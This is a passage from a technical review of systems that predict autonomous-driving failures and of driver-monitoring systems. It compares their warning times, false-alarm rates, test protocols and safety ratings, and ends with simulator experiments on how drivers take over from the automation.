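SelfOracle averages this error over recent frames and raises an alarm when the average crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a statistical distribution to the errors from normal driving and picked a value that only a chosen share of those errors, such as 5% or 1%, should exceed.

The study used 72 simulations, with three driving networks on three tracks in eight conditions. One condition was sunshine, and the other seven had darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these. A failure meant leaving the road or hitting something. An alarm counted as a success only if it fell in a window of about 3 s that ended more than 4 s before the failure.

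The headline result was that SelfOracle anticipated 77% of failures, up to 6 s ahead, with 1% false alarms. The detailed results show that the 77% and the 1% belong to different settings. For the best autoencoder, the figures per 3 s window were:

| Threshold set for | Failures anticipated | False alarms in normal sunshine | False alarms in added darkness or weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
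| 1% false alarms | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

An hour contains 1,200 such windows. The setting that caught 77% of failures would therefore give roughly 55 false alarms per hour in sunshine and 140 in bad conditions. The stricter setting would give about two in sunshine and 60 in bad conditions.

The 6 s figure also needs careful interpretation, because SelfOracle may have been detecting the weather rather than an approaching failure. To the researchers' surprise, performance fell only slightly when they required a longer gap between alarm and failure. They attributed this to the simulated weather, which worsened gradually and was already unusual long before the car left the road.

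### Disagreement within an ensemble

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used the driving network's own uncertainty as the warning signal. They trained the same network many times from different random starting points and ran the copies as an ensemble. Each copy outputs a steering angle, and the spread of those angles measures uncertainty. The copies tend to agree on familiar roads and to diverge in conditions their training covered poorly. They also tested a method that needs only one trained network, run repeatedly with random parts switched off, but it caught failures less reliably and took longer per image than a small ensemble.

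The test used 265 failures in the same simulator that SelfOracle was tested in. One group of failures happened in severe weather or darkness, a second in milder weather, and a third in sunshine after the researchers deliberately introduced faults into the driving network. The table shows the share of failures caught, averaged across the three groups.

| Monitor | 1 s before failure | 2 s before | 3 s before |
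|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% |

Much of the gap comes from failures caused by faulty networks. SelfOracle caught 41% of them three seconds ahead, while each ensemble caught 81%. The road looked normal, so SelfOracle's autoencoder, which was trained on normal images, had little to detect. Novelty scores failed on ordinary photographs for the same reason. In milder weather, the ensembles caught only 70% of failures three seconds ahead.

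An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 ms per image, but each network was only about 4.7 MB. Modern driving models need far more computation. DriveTransformer, for example, takes about 0.24 s per step on a data-centre graphics card, so running five copies would take either five cards or more than a second per step.

These cars only had to stay on the road at up to 30 mph, and Grewal and colleagues cite earlier simulator work in which 3 s of notice was enough at that speed. A driver who takes 2.5 s to respond would then have half a second left to steer back. The same driver would need 3.2 s of notice to brake at 1 g from 30 mph and stop before hitting an obstacle.

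### Takeovers in BMW test drives

The best evidence from real roads comes from BMW's development vehicles. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, treated the car as a black box and trained a predictor on up to ten seconds of data from before each switch-off. In *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021) collected more than 2,600 switch-offs from over six months of test drives. They trained a sequence-processing network to distinguish planned paths that ended in a switch-off from those that ended in successful driving.

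Kuhn then compared three kinds of input. The car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rotation gave an average accuracy of 78.8%, planned paths gave 79.6%, and camera images gave 85.1%. Combining all three gave 89.1%. Seven seconds ahead, the combined predictor still caught over 86% of switch-offs, with a false positive rate below 15%.

This monitor gives more notice than any other in this section, probably because of what its predictor learned. According to eeNews Europe's *Early warning system for self-driving cars*, the image model learned to recognise generally difficult situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead, while the model based on vehicle data detected sudden braking or swerving immediately before the failure. A seven-second warning therefore probably means that the car is approaching the kind of place where the system has often performed poorly. A supervising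 driver can use the warning to look up and take hold of the wheel, but it is a weaker claim than a prediction that this particular drive is about to go wrong.

A commuter might hear the same warning at the same junction every day. If a 15% false positive rate applied to each successive ten-second stretch of driving, the driver would get 54 false alarms per hour.

*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* explains that the labels come from switch-offs, which either automatic safety measures or the human can trigger. The predictor therefore learned partly to predict when BMW's test drivers would become uncomfortable, and customers may tolerate more or less than they did. TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* notes that the method can recognise only situations like those the fleet has already encountered, although every new critical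 situation on a test drive adds a training example.

### The Structured Representation Probe

Newer driving models use one large network to turn camera images into a planned path. Lists of numbers inside the network represent each nearby road user, the car's own motion and plan, and map elements such as lanes. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a small monitor that reads these lists without changing the driving model.

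The probe first gives each element a risk score ℓ, which is a weighted sum of its numbers. It uses separate weights for road users, the car itself and the map. It then pools the scores of all *N* elements:

*g* = *τ* log [ (1/*N*) ∑ exp(ℓₙ/*τ*) ]

The pooled score lies between the average and the maximum. If a scene has 49 harmless elements that score −3 and one dangerous pedestrian who scores 5, the average is −2.8, which would hide the pedestrian, but with *τ* = 1 the pooled score is 1.1. Dividing by *N* keeps a crowded scene from scoring high just because it contains more elements.

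The researchers tested the probe with three driving models on the 220 simulated routes in Bench2Drive. They trained it on 132 routes, chose its settings on 44 and tested it on the other 44. Failures included collisions, ignored red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. The labelling window was 2 s. For comparison, they built a monitor that measures how unstable the car's recent plans and controls are.

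| Driving model | AUROC, unstable-plan monitor | AUROC, probe | Failures caught by probe | Mean lead, all failures | Mean lead, caught failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.715 | 0.833 | 49.7% | 0.701 s | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 0.751 | 0.868 | 72.5% | 1.124 s | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 0.810 | 0.853 | 71.3% | 1.229 s | 1.7 s |

The mean lead over all failures counts each miss as zero. The last column divides that mean by the share of failures caught, which gives the average warning a driver would get when an alarm does come. The window also caps each lead at 2 s, so a continuous alarm that began 5 s before a crash would count as 2 s. When the researchers scored the same probe with a 3 s window, the lead for caught failures on DriveTransformer rose to about 1.8 s.

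The share of failures caught makes any monitor look better than it is, because a failure counts as caught if the monitor flags just one of the 40 frames in the window. A monitor that flagged one frame in twenty at random would catch 87% of failures. Real alarms come in clusters, which lowers that figure, but a monitor can still catch many failures by chance. One rival monitor had an AUROC of 0.496 on DriveTransformer, no better than chance, yet it caught 32% of failures with a mean lead of 0.337 s.

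All these figures are for a false alarm rate of 5% per frame. The simulator runs at 20 frames per second, or 72,000 per hour, so the probe would wrongly flag about 3,600 frames in an hour of safe driving. Because neighbouring frames are similar, the flags would merge into fewer alarms. There would be 180 false alarms per hour if each lasted one second, or 36 if each lasted five seconds. Liang, Lou and colleagues do not report the number of separate alarms.

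They chose the 5% threshold on the test routes, which a carmaker could not do. In a stricter test, they fixed the thresholds in advance and ran the probe on new routes. False alarm rates then ranged from 2.7% to 6.4% per frame. The probe caught 69% to 72% of failures on 220 new Bench2Drive routes and 50% to 68% on 20 routes from another benchmark, so it did not rely only on features peculiar to its training routes.

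### Whether a monitor needs to look inside

The argument for reading a model's internals is that they describe the scene before the network reduces it to a single path. They may show that the model only weakly detected a crossing pedestrian, whereas the planned path shows only that the car will continue. The probe also increased the driving models' computing time by only 0.2% to 2.7%.

Advani and colleagues tested whether this access gives a monitor any information it could not get otherwise. They trained one monitor on the internal features of VAD and another on ordinary information: the car's motion, its route command (such as "turn left") and its planned path. Both monitors predicted when the plan would differ from a human driver's path by more than 2 m on average. The monitor using internal features scored an AUROC of 0.868, and the one using ordinary information scored 0.924. Adding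 the internal features to the ordinary information did not help, giving a score of 0.917. The result was similar for LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car. A monitor using its internal features scored 0.780, and one using its output scored 0.825.

Predicting a gap between two paths is easier when the monitor has one of them as input, so the researchers also tested physical dangers whose labels depended on information that the output monitor lacked. For planned paths that would touch the road boundary, the monitor using the ordinary information still did better, at 0.818 against 0.780. For paths that would pass within 1 m of another road user, the two monitors were almost equal, at 0.703 and 0.705. This last danger is the closest to a collision, and both monitors did much worse at predicting it than at predicting the gap between paths.

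Some of the high scores also come from distinguishing turns from straight roads, which is of little use to a driver. When the task was to predict errors of more than 10° in the car's final heading, the route command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, where most of the errors happened, every monitor scored close to chance.

The probe outperformed the unstable-plan monitor on all three driving models, but this need not contradict the audit. The unstable-plan monitor was a fixed summary of recent plans and controls, while the strongest competing monitor in the audit was a network trained on the car's motion, command and plan together. Liang, Lou and colleagues did not test the probe against such a network, but their results suggest that such a network would have done well. On DriveTransformer, a probe that read only the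 representation of the car's own motion and plan achieved a mean lead of 0.704 s, as good as the full version. Removing that representation reduced the share of failures caught from 49.7% to 31.0%.

The audit is also limited because it used recordings, in which the car's errors had no consequences. The probe had to predict failures that happened as the model drove, and internal features might be more useful there. Until someone shows that adding them improves a well-trained output monitor in that setting, the ordinary outputs are the better starting point. Suppliers and safety assessors can also use these outputs without access to the inside of the model.

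### EvoEye

Baidu's Apollo divides driving among separate modules, which exchange messages that a monitor can read. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a small network to estimate the risk of a collision within the next 3 s. Its input is the last five frames (a quarter of a second) of messages from the perception, prediction, planning and control modules.

The monitor was tested in two kinds of simulated scene. On a highway, other vehicles cut in or braked suddenly. At an intersection, the car had to get through turning and crossing traffic with no signal protecting it. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, the median warning came 4.2 s before a collision on the highway and 2.8 s before one at the intersection.

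The monitor missed only one of 124 collisions at this setting, but it raised alarms in most of the runs that ended safely. The last column of the table follows from the reported precision, which is the share of runs with an alarm that ended in a collision.

| Scene | Target false alarm rate per frame | Collisions caught | Crash-free runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 25 of 25 | about 42 of 50 |
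| Highway | 1% | 21 of 25 | about 30 of 50 |
| Intersection | 5% | 98 of 99 | about 26 of 33 |
| Intersection | 1% | 64 of 99 | about 4 of 33 |

The highway runs lasted about 22 s on average, so 42 alarms in 50 safe runs amounts to more than two per minute. These scenes were deliberately risky, and uneventful driving should produce fewer. The false alarms also cast doubt on the median warning time of 4.2 s, because the network was trained to predict collisions within 3 s. Some of the earlier alarms may have been responses to a danger that was already developing, but others may have been false alarms that happened to be followed by a collision.

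A simple rule based on time to collision, the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed, still did worse. It flagged every intersection run, safe or not, and gave 1.1 s of warning before the collisions. It detected none of the highway collisions. An autoencoder in the style of SelfOracle, which measured how unusual the messages were, reached an AUROC of 0.579 on the highway and 0.714 at the intersection. Training the new monitor on past collisions worked better, giving 0.774 and 0.918 from the same messages.

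EvoEye is named for a further step that uses the monitor's errors to choose new simulations. At the 5% setting, the share of dangerous frames the monitor flagged rose from 48.9% to 56.4% on the highway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the intersection after six hours of this training.

### Time for a driver, or only for the brakes

A car can stop before hitting a stationary obstacle if its speed is at most twice the braking rate multiplied by the lead time left when braking begins. The table is based on an assumed takeover time of 2.5 s for the driver and no delay for automatic braking.

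| Lead | Driver, braking at 1 g | Driver, braking at 5 m/s² | Automatic, braking at 1 g | Automatic, braking at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 s (probe on DriveTransformer) | too late to brake | too late to brake | 99 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 2.8 s (EvoEye, intersection) | 21 km/h | 11 km/h | 198 km/h | 101 km/h |
| 4.2 s (EvoEye, highway) | 120 km/h | 61 km/h | 297 km/h | 151 km/h |

The probe warns too late for a human to take over. With its average warning on DriveTransformer, the car would hit the obstacle about a second before a typical driver touched the brake. A driver who was already watching might respond sooner, but would probably have noticed the danger without the alarm. EvoEye's intersection warning gives a driver almost no time to respond. Its typical highway warning gives just enough time for an average driver who brakes as hard as possible, and half of its highway warnings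 came later than that.

Automatic braking could act within any of these lead times, but it needs far fewer false alarms than a chime does because needless hard braking endangers the traffic behind. At the false alarm rates in these tests, a carmaker could let the monitor trigger only mild actions, such as easing off the accelerator, preparing the brakes or alerting the driver to look at the road, and leave hard braking until radar or another sensor confirmed an obstacle. Of the predictors tested on traffic, only the one trained on BMW's takeovers gave a driver comfortable time to respond, and its warning is best understood as a prompt to supervise more closely for the next few seconds.

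## How driver-monitoring systems work and how they score in standard tests

A prompt to supervise more closely has no effect if the driver ignores it. Driver-monitoring systems treat physical signs, such as force on the steering wheel or gaze direction, as evidence that the driver is supervising.

### What each sensor measures

Some driver-monitoring systems use steering torque, the twisting force that the driver's hands apply to the wheel, to infer whether the driver is holding the wheel and therefore paying attention. Either inference can be wrong, because hands resting lightly on the wheel may produce too little torque to register, and a driver with a firm grip may be looking at a phone. In 2020 the NTSB repeated a recommendation that six carmakers relying on torque alone develop a more effective method of monitoring drivers.

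Touch sensing uses electrodes in the steering wheel rim to detect the change in capacitance when a hand touches it, even with a light grip. Like torque sensing, it does not show where the driver is looking.

A camera aimed at the driver's face gives more direct evidence. It usually works in infrared, so the car can light the face at night without dazzling the driver. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes and how far the eyelids are open. Head direction is the easiest to measure, but it can't show that a driver facing forward has lowered only the eyes to a phone. Eye direction can show this, and eyelid opening gives evidence of sleepiness.

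The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates the safety of new cars. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) calls a shift of gaze an "owl" movement if the driver turns their head and a "lizard" movement if they move mainly their eyes. To earn points, a driver-monitoring system must work for drivers of all skin tones, for drivers wearing face masks, and in light from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux in full daylight. The system may fail if the driver wears very dark sunglasses or a cap, or has a hand on top of the wheel, but the car must then tell the driver within ten seconds that it isn't working. Sunglasses are judged by how dark they are at the camera's wavelength, so lenses that look black may still let through enough infrared for the system to work.

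A driver monitor can itself degrade. If eye tracking fails while head tracking continues, the car can still detect a turned head but not lowered eyes.

### From image to alert

The software first locates the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes, to calculate the position and direction of the head. It then finds the pupils and estimates a line of gaze. It uses a three-dimensional model of the cabin to work out which zone that line meets, such as the windscreen, a mirror, the central screen or the driver's lap. If the zone is off the road, the software starts a timer, and the car gives an alert when the time limit is reached.

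Small errors in angle matter because the zones lie close together. On a surface 70 cm from the eyes, an error of 3° moves the estimated gaze target by almost 4 cm, which may be enough to confuse the speedometer with a phone beside it. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) argues that a system that separates these zones reliably can allow a longer look at a mirror than at a phone. A system that cannot has to apply the stricter limit to both, and will annoy drivers with more alerts. The geometry supports this argument, although Seeing Machines has an interest in making it because it sells driver-monitoring technology.

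Errors in single images can also interrupt the timing of a look away from the road. At 30 images per second, a 3 s look away covers 90 images. If the software wrongly labelled 1% of such images as "road", and the errors were independent, only about 40% of these looks would give an unbroken run of "away" labels. In the rest, a timer that resets at every "road" label would restart at least once. Smoothing the labels over several images prevents this but adds a short delay.

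Alerts usually escalate from a message on the instrument panel to a sound, then to a vibration or a pulse of the brakes, and finally to slowing the car. A message alone is the gentlest alert and the easiest to miss, because the driver who needs it is looking elsewhere. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, published timings from its tests in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). When the test driver looked away and held a phone-sized foam block in both hands, Lexus Teammate gave visual and audible alerts after 4 s and began an emergency slowdown after 16 s. A Nissan system gave both alerts after about 6 s and pulsed the brakes after about 21 s.

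### Two timer rules

A single-glance timer measures how long the driver has continuously looked away from the road. It triggers an alert when that time reaches a limit *T*, but even a brief glance at the road resets the timer to zero. Ford's timer in the Mach-E worked largely this way, and the NTSB found that such glances could keep postponing the alert.

A cumulative timer adds up separate looks away. Let *g*(*u*) be 1 while the eyes are off the road and 0 while they are on it. The total at time *t* is

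*C*(*t*) = ∫ *g*(*u*) d*u*, taken from *s* to *t*

where *s* is either 30 s ago or the end of the last look ahead that lasted at least *r* seconds, whichever is later. The alert comes when *C* reaches 10 s. Looks ahead shorter than *r* pause the count but do not erase it.

The NTSB gives *r* as 2 s in its description of the Euro NCAP rule, but the protocol sets no figure. It ends the count once the driver has looked ahead long enough to interpret the road situation fully. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires the laboratory to test each car against the reset time its manufacturer declares. The protocol also accepts other ways of detecting repeated short looks, so two cars with full points may behave differently.

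The table applies both rules to a driver who repeats the same pattern of looks, with *T* = 3 s and *r* = 2 s.

| Repeated pattern | Share of time looking away | Single-glance timer | Cumulative timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s away, 0.5 s ahead | 75% | no alert | alert after 13 s |
| 1 s away, 1.9 s ahead | 34% | no alert | alert after 27 s |
| 2.9 s away, 2 s ahead | 59% | no alert | no alert |

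The cumulative rule alerts a driver who only glances briefly at the road between looks away, which the single-glance rule never does. But a driver who looks away about a third of the time gets an alert, while one who looks away 59% of the time gets none because each 2 s look ahead resets the count. Without the reset, the second driver would get an alert after 16 s, but so would many drivers checking mirrors and instruments in heavy traffic.

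The cumulative rule, like Ford's five-second timer, is too slow for a sudden hazard. A car travelling at 33.4 m/s, the speed used in the earlier examples, covers 434 m in 13 s.

### What current rules require

Some driver-monitoring requirements are law, and others are conditions for a good safety rating. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) covers only Level 2 systems, whereas the European requirements on distraction also apply when the driver is steering.

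| Rules | Status | What they ask of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, 2026 | Voluntary; earns rating points | Detect one look away of 3 to 4 s, looks away that total 10 s within 30 s, phone use, drowsiness and closed eyes |
| EU distraction-warning rules | Law for new models since 2024 and for all new cars from July 2026 | Monitor gaze and warn a distracted driver, in manual driving and in partial automation |
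| UN Regulation 171 | Approval rules for Level 2 systems | Monitor the driver for disengagement and warn |
| IIHS, 2024 | Voluntary US rating | For top marks on alerts: two kinds within 10 s, and a third kind or an emergency slowdown within 20 s |

Euro NCAP lets the manufacturer choose a limit between 3 and 4 s for a single long look away from the road. It gives no points for warning a driver who looks too long at a mirror or the instrument panel, because such looks are part of driving. It does give points if, during these looks, the car makes the forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking act at least 0.2 s earlier than it would for an attentive driver. This change must take effect within 1 s of the driver looking away from the road.

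At 80 km/h, a car travels 4.4 m in a fifth of a second. A car braking at 1 g that is 4.4 m short of its stopping distance would hit the obstacle at about 34 km/h. This use of the driver monitor also suits the available time better than a chime, because it takes effect during the critical glance away from the road and does not depend on the driver's reaction. It helps only if the car detects the obstacle.

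The two rating programmes differ most over a driver who never responds. Euro NCAP treats drivers as unresponsive if they do not look up within 3 s of a distraction warning, or if their eyes stay closed for 6 s. To earn the points for this case, the car must start slowing to a safe stop or a very low speed within 5 s of the start of a further, distinct warning. For a driver staring at their lap, this means the car must start slowing within 11 or 12 s of the driver looking down. IIHS accepts a slowdown that begins within 35 s. At 33.4 m/s, a car would travel about 400 m unsupervised under the Euro NCAP limit and about 1,170 m under the IIHS limit. IIHS also wants the car to call for help and to lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

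In the United States these standards remain voluntary. The NTSB reported in March 2026 that NHTSA had made no regulatory progress on performance standards for driver monitoring, although the agency was continuing its research and had presented early results in November 2025. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitors in all new Level 2 cars to warn about accumulated short glances and to tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in the same line of sight.

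### Cameras against steering-wheel sensors

The American Automobile Association's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) compared the two approaches on a Californian toll road. Four researchers took turns driving four cars at 63 mph in ten-minute stretches, by day and by night. A colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic, and another car drove ahead as a shield. The driver took both hands off the wheel and either looked down with the head up or turned head and eyes towards the centre console. After each alert, the driver looked up and held the wheel for about 5 s, then let go and looked away again.

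| Cars | Sensor | Time to alert | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Escalade, Subaru Forester (2021) | infrared camera | 5 to 8 s on average | 140 to 225 m |
| Tesla Model 3 (2020) | steering wheel | 37 to 39 s | 1.0 to 1.1 km |
| Hyundai Santa Fe (2021) | steering wheel | under 20 s to about 2 min | under 0.6 km to about 3.4 km |

On average, the camera systems alerted drivers about 50 s sooner. Darkness did not notably affect them, as expected of infrared cameras. The Subaru reacted about 4 s sooner to a turned head than to lowered eyes.

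The gap partly reflects the choice of timer, as well as the sensor. The Tesla's delay hardly varied, which suggests that its software waited for a fixed period. A carmaker could shorten that period, but a system with a torque sensor would then give more needless alerts to drivers whose hands rest lightly on the wheel, so designers using a weak sensor have a reason to choose a longer delay. AAA's headline finding that camera systems kept drivers engaged for about five times as much of the time reflects how often the alerts came, because the researchers fixed the length of each return of attention to the road at 5 s. AAA does not present the finding as a measure of how real drivers behave.

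The researchers also tried to avoid alerts by imitating signs of attention, without any devices. The average time between alerts rose to more than five minutes with the steering-wheel systems and more than two minutes with the camera systems, though the drivers found the cameras harder to deceive. The test covered only two cars of each kind, all now several years old, so it is better evidence of what the two approaches can do than of how today's cars perform. The Model 3, for example, had a cabin camera, but its software at the time did not use it to monitor the driver.

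Low sun on the driver's face modestly delayed both camera systems when the driver moved only their eyes. Standard tests largely avoid this condition. Euro NCAP tells laboratories not to drive towards or away from direct sunlight, and IIHS requires the sun to be at least 15° above the horizon when the car drives towards it. A low sun ahead shines into the forward camera as well as onto the driver's face, so it can weaken the car's monitoring of both the road and the driver when the driver is most needed.

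### The IIHS ratings

In March 2024 IIHS published ratings for 14 Level 2 systems. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. None was good.

The engineers covered the driver-facing camera, obscured the driver's face, and had the driver look down or hold the foam block. They ran most tests three times and counted the worst result. A system passed the eye, head and hand tests if it gave an alert within 15 s. A car travelling at 33.4 m/s could therefore take 14 s to react to lowered eyes, cover 468 m in that time, and still pass. Separate tests covered the alerts, the response to a driver who ignored them, and whether the automation would run with the seat belt undone or emergency braking switched off.

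Failures in seven categories add penalty points, and a total of 9 or less earns a good rating. The table, from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, shows four of the categories for five systems. The totals follow from the scoring rules and include all seven categories.

| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Penalty points | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
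| Lexus Teammate | marginal | good | acceptable | good | 21 | acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | marginal | acceptable | marginal | acceptable | 45 | marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | poor | good | good | good | 46 | marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | acceptable | good | marginal | poor | 73 | poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta), 2023 software | poor | acceptable | acceptable | poor | 110 | poor |

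The overall rating is a poor guide to how well a car monitors its driver. Ford's two systems had the best driver-monitoring scores of the 14 systems. They responded immediately when the camera or the driver's face was covered, and failed only to detect when the driver's hands were busy. But 50 of the 73 points in BlueCruise's overall rating came from the category for seat belts, emergency braking and lane-departure protection.

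Super Cruise, by contrast, alerted quickly enough to earn top marks for reminders when a driver was looking down, but it scored poor on driver monitoring. This is probably because of a rule that gives no credit for tracking the eyes or head unless the car also reacts properly to a covered camera, and to a hidden face in at least one of two tests. The rule makes sense because a monitor offers no protection if it fails silently when something blocks its view. But a system rated poor under this rule can still work well when its camera has a clear view.

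The systems did worse when drivers ignored the car altogether. Seven gave no combined alert, such as a light with a sound, within the first 15 s, and three took no emergency action. Only GM's system did all of the following: slow the car, call for help and lock the driver out of the partial automation.

These ratings are old. IIHS's table still lists the same 14 systems, from model years 2021 to 2024, and its news releases from May to October 2026 announce no new round of ratings. Both Tesla entries used software from before a December 2023 recall, and IIHS expected carmakers to improve their systems quickly through software updates.

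### Drowsiness and alcohol

Unlike distraction, which can begin in a moment, drowsiness usually builds up over minutes, so a monitor has time to gather evidence. A common measure, PERCLOS, is the share of time, often over one minute, that the eyelids are at least 80% closed. Some older methods use drifting and sudden corrections in the driver's steering, but most of this evidence is missing in a Level 2 car because the automation does the steering.

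Euro NCAP judges drowsiness by the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A system must detect drowsiness by the time the driver passes level 7. It may spend up to ten minutes at 50 km/h or more learning the driver's normal behaviour, so it may miss drowsiness in someone who sets off exhausted. Detecting closed eyes partly makes up for this. Euro NCAP counts a closure of 1 to 2 s as a microsleep and one of 3 s or more as sleep. A car travelling at 33.4 m/s covers 100 m in 3 s.

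A laboratory can easily test the response to closed eyes, because a test driver can shut them on cue, but nobody can safely become drowsy or drunk for a road test. To assess detection of drowsiness and drunkenness, Euro NCAP relies on a dossier in which the manufacturer explains its method, and reserves the right to investigate. A high score is therefore better evidence that a car can time a 3 s look at the central screen than that it can detect a drowsy driver.

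Alcohol impairment is harder still to detect, because a drunk driver can sit upright with their eyes open and on the road. The protocol offers two of its 25 driver-monitoring points for detecting impairment not caused by fatigue, and it sets no detailed requirements for the warning. Locks that stop a drunk driver from starting the car do not count toward these points. In the United States, the NTSB found that NHTSA had missed the legal deadline for requiring technology to prevent impaired driving in all new passenger vehicles.

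### Looking without understanding

A gaze tracker measures only whether the driver's eyes point in the right direction. When a Mach-E approaches a stopped car, the driver must also notice the car, realise that it is not moving and that the automation will not brake, and decide to act. In experiments, some drivers have looked at a hazard and still failed to act in time.

The tracker also estimates only the direction of the driver's gaze, so it may not distinguish a phone at the top of the steering wheel from the road beyond it, which can lie in almost the same direction. Euro NCAP includes this phone position in its advanced phone-use test, where a system has to detect the phone or recognise the pattern of glances towards it.

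Mind-wandering produces even fewer measurable signs. The NTSB lists it as a form of unintentional disengagement, and Euro NCAP awards no points for detecting it. A monitor could look for indirect signs, such as eyes that stay fixed ahead instead of moving between the traffic and the mirrors. But an attentive driver on an empty motorway may also stare ahead, so alerts based on that sign would often be false.

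The reset time in the cumulative rule is the closest these standards come to measuring the driver's understanding. The timer resets after the driver has watched the road for a couple of seconds, on the assumption that this is long enough to take in the scene. That may be true on an empty road but not when several vehicles are changing lanes, and the reset time is the same in both situations.

### What false alerts cost

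Drivers who tire of false alerts can ignore the monitor or switch it off. The best evidence on how owners react is *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025), an IIHS survey of 3,475 US owners. DriverFocus uses a camera and also works when the driver is steering. Among those who used it, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 37% a drowsiness alert.

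Most drivers accepted the alerts. About 87% drove with the system on for all or most trips, 70% would want it again, and 64% of users agreed that it made them a safer driver. Only 4% had turned it off in their profile settings, mostly because it gave too many alerts or annoyed them.

Owners regarded some alerts as false. Cox and colleagues think owners overestimated how many were false because some did not know which behaviours should trigger an alert. For example, a driver who looks at the central screen for several seconds to change the music may call the alert false even though the monitor worked as intended. Owners also reported few distractions that the monitor missed, but this is weak evidence that it rarely misses them, since a distracted driver is unlikely to notice that no alert came. A survey also cannot provide a false alarm rate per hour, which would require comparing the alerts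 with a recording of where each driver was looking.

Euro NCAP checks for nuisance alerts with a drive on public roads, during which the test driver notes every irrelevant alert, such as a distraction warning while looking at the road. If the problem is serious, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points. Once the driver has acknowledged the first distraction warning, a car may suppress further ones until the next journey if it also warns of collisions or brakes earlier when the driver looks away. This earlier response stays active while the distraction warnings are suppressed, so the driver keeps some protection.

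## Simulator and test-track experiments on drivers who must take over

A driver who heeds every alert must still steer or brake correctly when the automation fails. Researchers study these takeovers in simulators and on closed tracks, where they can stage the same failure for many drivers without endangering them.

### The standard experiment

The automation drives for a few seconds to half an hour before something goes wrong. In Level 3 experiments, the car then signals the driver to take over with a sound, a light or a vibration, while in experiments on silent failures it gives no signal. For example, the simulated car in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) overtakes on a two-lane road and cuts across the path of a motorcyclist it has failed to detect. The positions of the other vehicles change between trials so that participants cannot learn which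 motorcyclist is in danger.

The researchers then measure how quickly the driver responds and how well the driver controls the car afterwards, for example how far it strays from its lane or how close it comes to the obstacle.

The measured response time depends on what counts as a response. Liang and colleagues systematically reviewed 100 articles and found two conventions. Some studies measure the time to the first touch, such as when the hands return to the wheel. Others measure the time to the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2° or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. The review uses the later point, partly because the time to first touch varies little between situations and may be mostly reflex. A deliberate input can still be wrong or too weak, so a short takeover time does not guarantee a safe outcome.

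These experiments are good at establishing cause and effect because researchers can, for example, assign drivers to different warnings at random while keeping the road and the hazard the same. But an hour in a simulator cannot reproduce months of commuting with a system that almost never fails, or the danger of a real crash. Participants also tend to expect a test. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that drivers take about 1 s longer to respond to an unpredictable takeover request than drivers who have already experienced one.

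### Takeover times when the car gives a request

That estimate comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the largest that Liang and colleagues draw on. It covered 520 cases from the literature and produced the 2.72 s average mentioned earlier. The study means ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, and individual drivers must have varied more, because each mean averages over several people.

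Takeover times have been shorter in real cars than in simulators. The review's average for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers is 1.14 s. Many of the drivers were probably professionals waiting to intervene, so the difference may be due more to the drivers than to the simulators.

Drivers generally take longer to take over when they have more time. Each row below is one experiment from the review. The time budget is measured from the takeover request, and the last column is that budget minus the mean takeover time.

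| Speed | Time budgets tested | Mean takeover time | Mean time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 s, 7 s | 2.1 s, 2.9 s | 2.9 s, 4.1 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 s, 8 s | 2.3 s, 2.8 s | 1.7 s, 5.2 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 s, 7 s | 1.8 s, 1.8 s | 2.3 s, 5.2 s |
| 64 km/h | 5 s, 8 s, 10 s | 2.1 s, 2.5 s, 2.6 s | 3.0 s, 5.6 s, 7.4 s |
| 60 km/h | 3 s, 7 s, 11 s, 15 s | 2.1 s, 3.0 s, 3.5 s, 3.1 s | 0.9 s, 4.0 s, 7.5 s, 11.9 s |

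Drivers used only a small part of the extra time before acting, so a longer time budget left them more time to manoeuvre. The meta-analysis also found that longer budgets led to slower but better takeovers. A driver who takes over slowly may therefore be sensibly checking the mirrors first, and the same person's takeover time can vary with the budget.

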